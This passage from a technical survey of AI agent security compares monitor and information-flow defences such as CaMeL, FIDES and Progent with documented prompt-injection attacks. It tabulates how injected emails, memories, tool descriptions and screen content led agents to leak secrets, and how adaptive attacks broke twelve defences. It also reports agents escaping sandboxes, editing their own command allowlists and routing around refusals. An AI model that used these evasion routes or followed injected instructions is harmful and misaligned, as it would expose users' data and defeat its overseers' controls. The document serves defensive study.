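This argument leaves out one case. Suppose φ₁ requires a harmless result and φ₂ a useful one. A hostile email makes the creative part propose a summary along with a call that forwards the salary file. The summary is useful, so the creative part has met its requirement, and the filter correctly rejects the proposal. The user gets nothing, although neither part has failed. The bound on *p* therefore holds only if an empty result satisfies φ here, which it should not if the user made an honest request that the agent could have completed safely.

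The separation is still useful for reasoning about harm, and it resembles the monitors described earlier. For instance, Villa and colleagues recommend that a separate filter judge every policy change that Progent's model proposes. They define what a proof would have to establish, but they do not derive values of *p* or ε for any real model or reduce an agent's security to a hard mathematical problem.

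### What an equilibrium bounds

An equilibrium in a security game bounds the expected loss under stated payoffs, but the loss in a single run can be higher. In the two-channel game, the average loss is 3.33, but on the one day in three when the reviewer does not check mail, an attack by mail causes the full loss of 10.

The bound also applies to one attack at a time. If an attacker tries by mail on ten days and the reviewer chooses independently each day, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is

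1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 98.3%

For a leaked salary file, this probability matters more than the average, since the company cannot take the file back after the first success.

The bound also does not cover targets that the defender left out of the game. If the assistant can upload files through a browser, and an attack through that channel causes a loss of 8, the attacker can use it instead of mail or invitations. The expected loss is then at least 8, however the reviewer divides the checks between the other two channels.

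## Assumptions of the proofs compared with deployed systems

A monitor that checks every tool call cannot prevent harm that the agent causes without making one. The seven assumptions behind Dongol's relative-security theorems assume away this gap and several others. Most other guarantees for agents depend on similar conditions.

Most of the failures in the table come from attacks on real agents described in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. The case about refusals comes from *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what an AI assistant may do. The first row mentions a version of FIDES for developers, which Microsoft describes in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

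| Assumption | What it requires | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or change its steps. | CaMeL's interpreter meets this. Microsoft's version of FIDES does not, because the model chooses each step. |
| Complete mediation | The model cannot call a tool or read from an untrusted source without the monitor, which handles requests one by one. | Some command-line assistants printed model output that contained hidden control codes, and the terminal executed them. |
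| Mediated reads | Untrusted content enters the model's context only after the monitor allows the read. | AgentDojo's test program meets this. An agent with an unmonitored browser does not. |
| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see. | Coding agents look for another route after a refusal, which an attacker may notice. |
| Limited observation | The attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor the agent's internal steps. | Microsoft 365 Copilot hid private data in a link in its reply, and the user's click sent the data to the attacker. |
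| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content. | ChatGPT's memory feature kept an injected instruction for later conversations. |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to any source of trusted input. | Amp, a coding agent, could edit its own list of permitted commands when an injection told it to. |

Dongol's fence theorem also requires the model to obey injections on a schedule fixed beforehand, which conflicts with the case about refusals. Suppose the monitor refuses an injected request to send mail, and the agent then visits a web page on the attacker's server. The agent's next move depends on the monitor's reply, so the attacker can infer the refusal from the visit.

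Dongol excludes tools whose reply depends on the request, such as web search, because an attacker who runs a search engine could choose the results after seeing the query. The query may already contain the user's data.

The isolation that a proof assumes can fail in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped their isolated environments and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

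### Eleven attacks on real agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* checks eleven attacks against five security principles (least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance, secure information flow and allowance for human error). All eleven violated secure information flow. The table lists the other principles each attack violated and a change that could have stopped it. For the attacks involving ChatGPT's memory, Cursor and Operator, the paper lists slightly different principles in different places, and the table combines them.

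| Target | What the attack did | Other principles | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memory | Saved an instruction that sent later conversations to the attacker | Tamper resistance, least privilege | Keep outside text out of memory and limit which servers the app can contact |
| Claude Code | Read secret keys and sent them out through the network command `ping` | Least privilege | Limit commands and their arguments to what the task needs |
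| DeepSeek | Ran a script in the user's browser that stole the login token | Complete mediation | Separate uploaded text from executable web code |
| Command-line assistants | Used hidden control codes to change the clipboard or send data out | Complete mediation | Remove the codes before the terminal receives them |
| Claude operating a computer | Got the agent to copy a command from a web page and run it in a terminal | Least privilege, human error | Require consent before text moves from browser to terminal |
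| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hid private mail in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation | Check links for hidden data and ask before reading sensitive data |
| Cursor | Used a planted support ticket to extract passwords and keys | Least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance | Limit the agent to the folders it is working on |
| Devin (open port) | Published the agent's entire file system on the web | Least privilege | Restrict ports from outside the sandbox |
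| Devin (secrets) | Sent out secret settings through the shell or browser | Least privilege | Block unknown servers and deny access to secret files by default |
| ChatGPT Operator | Copied personal data from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Human error | Isolate sites or control the flow of data between them |
| Amp | Changed its own settings so that malicious commands ran automatically | Tamper resistance | Prevent the agent from changing its security settings |

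According to the analysis, these principles could have prevented the attacks, but this was not tested by rebuilding the products and repeating the attacks. Ten of the eleven cases come from one security blog, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

Some repairs also need a policy that nobody can fully write in advance. For example, a list of safe web addresses for Copilot could never be complete, and the files that Cursor needs depend on the task. In the Claude Code case, the product already asked for approval before many commands that could contact unknown servers, but its developers had exempted `ping`. This command looks up the name of the server it contacts, and the attacker put the stolen keys into that name, so a monitor that enforced the policy perfectly would still have allowed the leak.

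### Who assigns the first label

Label rules determine how trust and secrecy spread, but someone has to assign the initial labels. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, regard that assignment as part of the trusted computing base and found it under-specified in every system they surveyed.

Microsoft's release shows how much of this work falls to developers. In May 2026, the company added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a software library for building agents, as an experimental feature. The library carries labels through tool calls and checks them before a call runs. The developer supplies the following:

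- a label for the data each tool returns, marking it as trusted or untrusted and as public, private or "user identity", the most sensitive level;
- a rule for each sensitive tool, such as a ban on untrusted context or a limit on how confidential the context may be;
- a second model to process hidden text, since the library by default hides untrusted results from the main model;
- a choice between refusing a forbidden call outright and asking a person to approve it.

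The three confidentiality levels are simpler than the sets of permitted readers in the original FIDES design. They cannot express, for instance, that Alex and Priya may read a message but Marco may not.

A tool without a label counts as trusted and public. Microsoft describes an agent that reads bug reports from strangers and can write files. If the developer labels the reports as untrusted, a rule on `write_file` stops a hostile report from making the agent overwrite a file. If the developer forgets the label, the reports count as trusted and the rule allows the call. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That default would block some harmless calls, but it would also block the hostile write when the developer forgets the label.

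Users can also cause a wrong label by pasting someone else's text into a request, because the system labels the whole message as trusted. It could label pasted text separately, but only if the interface records which words the user pasted.

Tool descriptions raise the same problem. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which each tool's provider writes the description that the model reads. Others load "skills", or packages of instructions. In a tool poisoning attack, the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents have to follow tool descriptions and skills to use the tools, but that it is hard to establish where an instruction came from.

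FIDES's formal model treats the tool list as trusted and public, so a poisoned tool description leaves the conversation's label unchanged. If the description contains an instruction for the mail assistant to send the salary file to an outsider, the policy that requires a trusted call allows it, but the policy that checks permitted readers still blocks it. Microsoft's more lenient sample policy, which accepts either a trusted conversation or permitted readers, would let the file go out.

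Digital signatures can establish where an instruction came from. In a system by Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, each prompt carries a signature, a link to the prompt it was derived from and a policy. A derived prompt gets the policy

policy(child) = policy(parent) ∩ policy(tool) ∩ policy(organisation)

where an action is allowed only if all three policies allow it, and denied if any of them denies it. Permissions can therefore only shrink from one prompt to the next. If the user's original policy denies access to passwords, no later prompt can restore it.

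Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system detected every attack in their tests with no false alarms. The tests covered representative attacks from six categories, and Rajagopalan works for the company whose platform they used. A valid signature does not make a text safe. If the user pastes a hostile email and the program signs the message, the signature is valid because the message did come from the user.

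### Memory that outlives the session

In the attack on ChatGPT's macOS app, a hostile document or website had to reach the model only once. The injected instruction entered the app's "Memories" feature, which stores information about the user for later conversations. The app then sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server, even if the user closed the original document and started a new chat.

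In Dongol's Session Loop, the monitor restores `send` after clearing the conversation. The reasoning behind this step fails if the program then loads a saved memory containing a hostile instruction, because the model again has both the instruction and `send`. Dongol therefore requires a fresh session to clear everything the model retains from untrusted content, not only the visible conversation.

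A cautious remedy is to treat loading a memory as an untrusted read. Under a fence, however, the mail assistant would lose `send_mail` at the start of every session that uses memory. Storing a label with each memory, as *SPA* does with its results, lets the assistant keep `send_mail` when the memory came only from trusted data. In Microsoft's library, a developer who lets an agent save notes must also label the tool that reads them back. Otherwise, a note copied from a hostile email returns as trusted and public.

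Rajagopalan and Rao protect memory with a chain of hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data changes:

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA256(Hₙ ‖ signature of the request ‖ result)

Each fingerprint depends on the previous one, so inserting or deleting a record breaks the chain and exposes the tampering. If the agent reads a hostile email through a permitted call, the chain remains valid and does not expose the attack, because the email is a genuine result of that call.

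### Approval by habit

Several systems ask the user to approve a call that their policy would otherwise refuse. Dongol's Call Approval protects against injected messages by requiring the user to approve the exact message, but it assumes that the user meant to approve it. If the user approves without reading, the monitor allows whatever the attacker proposed.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. Hyrax gives more direct evidence in a second-hand account of a test in which people reviewed 1,053 dangerous commands. They caught 143 (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937. The reviewers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used its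 data to argue for replacing manual review with its own classifier, and testers may be less careful than people whose own files are at stake.

Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises anything in the script.

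Asking human reviewers to approve more actions can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who become less careful with each request, and finds that the safest policy sends them only some of the risky actions. This result is a calculation, not an experiment with people. In the same paper, reviewers labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so even an attentive reviewer has no single correct answer to give.

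An attacker can exploit this fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. For instance, an email containing injected instructions could trigger a series of harmless prompts before the harmful one.

Automatic review avoids fatigue but still makes errors. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated systems, given deliberately ambiguous requests, missed some actions that exceeded the user's permission. If a classifier can approve exceptions, the guarantee also depends on that classifier, which an attacker can try to deceive.

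Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents and 3% of individual prompts. Plans may need more corrections, but users may also read them more carefully. If they do, approving a complete plan before the agent reads untrusted text would use their attention better than approving each call, at least for tasks that allow a fixed plan.

### Harm done by misleading text

Suppose a hostile email makes the mail assistant tell the manager that a supplier has changed its bank account. The monitor allows the summary, and the money is lost if the manager then pays the new account. The agent's monitor does not cover the payment, which takes place at the bank.

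Narisetty and colleagues note that controls on actions do not prevent such text, and that CaMeL's stated goals explicitly exclude it. Noninterference for integrity would forbid both the false summary and an honest one, because any useful summary of an email depends on what the email says. The system can keep the untrusted label on the summary and show the manager that the claim came from an outside email. This gives the manager a reason to check the claim but does not prevent the deception.

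The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot combined misleading text with a data leak. The agent only had to search the user's mail and write a reply containing a link. The data was sent out when the user clicked the link, so a rule covering only the agent's `send_mail` calls would not have applied.

### Agents that operate a screen

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried to protect such agents with a fixed plan. A policy can check a call such as `send_mail(to, subject, body)` because its meaning is clear, but the meaning of `click(x, y)` depends on what is at that position on the screen. The same click could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site.

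Agents that operate a computer through its screen normally process the screen before every action, which exposes the planner to everything on it. Foerster and colleagues instead have an isolated planner write the whole program in advance, with branches for situations that might arise. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen, a second call checks a prediction such as "a cookie notice is visible", and the program uses the yes-or-no answer to choose a branch. Because the planner never receives the screen's contents, it has to write branches for many situations that do not arise.

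| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Screen agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

About half of a screen agent's plan consists of fallback steps that do not run. On the 109 tasks used for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the protected agent solved 28.4% on the first attempt and 56.9% when the best of five attempts counted. The small open model UI-TARS solved 24.4% of all OSWorld tasks without protection and 29.0% with it, but the second figure counts the best of three attempts. The gain therefore does not show that the protected agent is better in ordinary use, where nobody knows in advance which attempt will succeed.

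The fixed plan prevents an attacker from adding actions, but not from influencing which planned action runs or where a click lands. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and tested two forms. In the first, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes closing any cookie notice, so the agent clicks the advertisement and opens the attacker's site. In the second, small pixel changes in an advertisement make the quarantined model return the wrong position for a button.

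The researchers also tested two defences. One compares the screenshot with the web page's underlying structure. It stopped the fake cookie notice in simple banners whose code identified them as advertisements, but failed when the attacker could rewrite that part of the code. The other uses independent models to check the quarantined model's answer. It had difficulty telling fake cookie notices from real ones without also blocking legitimate tasks, and the pixel attack evaded it even at a strict setting that produced many false alarms. The tests did not include CaMeL's and FIDES's data policies, which are hard to write for clicks whose meaning depends on what the screen shows.

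The fixed plan used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and adding the independent checkers raised this to 6.57 times. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the full history again at every step. On 60 tasks, the FIDES version solved 66.7% in the best of five attempts, and the version based on CaMeL solved 65.0%.

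## Tests with attackers who know the defence

Most of the tests of monitors and label systems described so far used fixed attacks, which nobody adjusted to the defence under test. An adaptive attacker studies the defence first and revises the attack after each failure. Write s(*a*, *D*) for the success rate of attack *a* against defence *D*, *L* for the attacks on a benchmark's list and *A* for all the attacks someone could write. Then

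average of s(a, D) over L ≤ maximum over L ≤ maximum over A

or in words: the benchmark's average cannot exceed the success rate of the best attack on its list, and an attacker may find a better one elsewhere. If 999 of 1,000 listed texts always fail and one always works, the benchmark reports 0.1%, but an attacker who knows the working text succeeds every time.

A list of attacks also becomes less useful as it becomes known. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) focuses its analysis on older models because newer ones were probably trained on the most widely used attack template. A low attack success rate may then show only that the model recognises the template.

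### Twelve broken defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed texts, scored the defended system's responses and used the scores to propose better texts. One method used the model's gradients, another trained a language model to write attacks, and a third had a language model rewrite the most promising candidates. Over 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. The researchers gave the automated attacks ample computing power, because a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of processors offers little protection against a determined attacker.

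| Approach | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden test the attacker should not know | MELON | 95% |
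| | Data Sentinel | above 80% |

The figures come from different benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. The contrast with fixed attacks is clearer. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against the two defences in the first row.

The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute task and raises an alarm if both runs request the same tool call. An automated search for attacks succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without information about this mechanism and in 95% with that information. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while hundreds of human participants together succeeded in all of them. Working attacks therefore existed where the search had found none, although a typical attacker does not have hundreds of people trying at once.

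All twelve defences depend on how a language model or classifier responds to the attacker's text. Their results show that a near-zero score on a fixed benchmark is poor evidence of security, but not that CaMeL or FIDES would fail in the same way, because none of the twelve is a deterministic check on tool calls.

### Success rates of current models

Developers have since made their models much more resistant. For its Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic used a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a public competition, supplied by the AI security testing company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Among models from developers other than Anthropic, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest success rate after 15 attempts, at 16.5%. Anthropic notes that Gemini 3.1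 Pro's results are not comparable because participants in the competition had attacked that model directly. An adaptive attacker has the same advantage against any model, since they can try attacks on it directly.

Rankings also depend on the attacks. Within 15 attempts, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded less often against Sol than against its sister models Terra (30.4%) and Luna (43.9%). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the reverse order in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, with average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Differences between developers are much larger. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that, in Gray Swan's newer public tracker, the probability that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds is 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's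 Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Anthropic also used an adaptive attacker on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The table gives the results for models with extended thinking. The probes are an additional safeguard that checks tool results for injected instructions.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
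|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fewer than one attempt in a hundred succeeded against Opus 5, yet a persistent attacker got through in about a third of the scenarios. For Opus 4.8, the probes stopped 70% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but protected only 8 of the 23 vulnerable scenarios. The attacker had the advantage of practising on the exact scenario it would face, which few real attackers can do. But the attacker had learned from earlier models, and one trained directly against Opus 5 might have done better.

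Attack success also depends on what the agent operates. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all attacks in one coding test, but when the same model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded in 17.8% of cases at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, though Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model tested.

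### Fewer incidents, but no upper limit

If the mail assistant received 10,000 hostile emails like those in Gray Swan's benchmark, about 310 would succeed at a success rate of 3.1%, and about 20 at 0.2%. This large reduction doesn't require anyone to write a policy. The model's own resistance also helps when a monitor has no action to refuse, such as when an email tries to make the assistant's summary false.

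An attacker can cause far more than the expected 20 incidents. An attacker who finds a text that works half the time can send it 10,000 times and succeed about 5,000 times. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore accepts that a robust model reduces the burden on other defences, but argues that security must not rely on the model alone.

A second model-based layer has the same limit. In some products, Anthropic combines its probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. Together the two layers would miss only 0.25% of attacks if each missed 5% independently, but an adaptive attacker searches for texts that both miss. Nasr and colleagues' attacks continued to work against several filters combined.

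### An adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues tested whether Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy drafted by a language model, withstands an attacker who knows how it works. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both to run the agent and to draft the policy. They paired the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites with every injection task and repeated the whole test three times.

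Progent can widen its policy during a run if a tool result seems to justify a further call. The adaptive attack targeted this step by presenting the malicious action as a necessary, already authorised part of the task, in the hope that the policy model would permit it.

| Suite | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility, Progent, standard attack |
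|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent resisted the adaptive attack, but the 2.6% is weak evidence of how well it would resist a stronger attacker. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording persuaded the policy model slightly more often but the agent much less often. In Banking, the adaptive attack did 1.8 points better than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues describe this increase as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than both deviations they report (0.7 and 1.3). An attacker who knew both results would use the adaptive text in Banking and the standard one in Slack, for an average of about 4.8%.

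Progent's drawbacks are clearer than its effect on security. In Workspace, where no attack succeeded even without a defence, Progent halved the share of completed tasks. Across the suites, it needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Progent's developers had obtained similar attack success rates, roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, when they attacked their own policy model with GPT-4o as the agent. Both results are encouraging, but the reproduction covers only one weak model and one handwritten attack. The researchers who ran it work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds agent security tools, and their work has not been peer reviewed. They did not try an optimised attack or one that uses only calls the policy permits.

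### Tasks that reveal new steps

A test of a defence also needs tasks hard enough to show how much the defence reduces the agent's ability to complete them. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. They built AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life that all require such changes. Every task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first, so an agent whose defence ignores all outside instructions fails the task. Tasks average 7.1 steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo.

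| Model | Utility, no defence | Utility, Progent | Utility, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 37.8% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 0% | 20.6% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 3.3% | 0% | 11.9% | 0.5% | 0% |

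CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because its fixed program cannot add steps that become apparent only during the task. This result follows from the choice of tasks, so it does not estimate how often CaMeL would fail in ordinary use. Progent's policy model often assigned the wrong permissions when it had more tools to choose from, and the errors accumulated until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. Li and colleagues told all agents never to ask the user for confirmation, so the results do not show how many more tasks the agents could have completed with a few approvals.

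DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can revise it under a validator's supervision, completed 30% to 37% of tasks with the three commercial models, while attacks succeeded in 0.8% to 3.1% of cases. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed 55% of tasks, and attacks succeeded 9% of the time. Li and colleagues consider such training the more practical approach, but they used a standard attack template and acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Meta SecAlign adaptively on AgentDojo, they succeeded 96% of the time. AgentDyn therefore provides strong evidence about lost utility, but only weak evidence about which defence would withstand a capable attacker.

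### Ways past a deterministic check

A model may follow an instruction that it ignored the first nineteen times. A deterministic check will refuse the same call every time unless the policy or the recorded state changes. However, an attacker who knows the policy can work out beforehand which calls it permits and look for a way to reach the goal using only those calls.

If the mail assistant may write to anyone in the company, an attacker who controls one employee's mailbox can have the salary file sent there. The two successful attacks on Randori also used a permitted action, a payment whose details the planner had endorsed. To test for such attacks, the attacker should search over permitted calls and their arguments, not over ways of wording a forbidden request.

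Attackers can also corrupt the information the check relies on. An attacker might plant text in a source that the system labels as trusted, have the agent save text to a memory that drops the text's label, or influence a model that drafts the policy. The check then works correctly, but on false information. Of these three attacks, Narisetty and colleagues tested only the one on the policy model.

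Where the policy allows exceptions, the attacker can try to persuade whoever approves them. The attacker's text must then look convincing in the approval prompt, whether or not it influences the agent. Progent simulates a vulnerable user who approves automatically, which is a useful worst case but does not show how often a real user would be deceived. To measure that, researchers need to test people reviewing an ordinary number of prompts.

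Attackers can also look for information leaked through timing or refusals, and for bugs in the enforcement software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore requires every interface the model can reach to withstand hostile use.

### What a sound test contains

Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy and tries several of these routes. Together with the weaknesses in the tests above, it suggests the following requirements:

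- **Full knowledge of the configuration.** Narisetty and colleagues let Progent update its policy during a run. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), which runs Progent on AgentDyn, leaves these updates off, so an attack on the updating step would have no target there. A result for "Progent" means little without this detail.
- **Several kinds of attacker.** Automated search and people find different attacks. The test should state how much effort each attacker had and report the most successful attack, not the average.
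- **A model that always obeys.** Researchers can replace the language model with a program that requests whatever the attacker wants. This separates the strength of the monitor from the model's reluctance, which may explain why the adaptive attack on Progent did worse in Slack.
- **Results by attempt and by scenario.** A low rate per attempt can hide a scenario in which the attacker eventually succeeds.
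- **Realistic tasks and an undefended baseline.** The test should include tasks whose steps appear in the data, and count completed tasks, approvals and extra computation. An attack that fails without any defence reveals nothing about the defence.
- **A reliable judge.** Nasr and colleagues warn that adversarial text can fool classifiers that score attacks, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

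No single test setup suits every system. *Evolution Under Fire* leaves CaMeL out of a second benchmark because a generic adapter could not represent its interpreter and policies without replacing the core of the defence.

As Anderson pointed out in 1972, a system may still be insecure even if a test meets all these requirements and finds no flaw. A proof covers every attacker of the stated kind, but only if its assumptions hold, and a test of the real software can expose a false assumption.

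When an attack succeeds, the theorem helps to locate the fault. If the salary file reaches an outsider even though the proved property forbids it, either the software has a bug or one of the assumptions is false, for instance because the file had the wrong label. If the file instead goes to a colleague's hijacked mailbox, as the policy permits, the company needs a stricter policy rather than a software fix.
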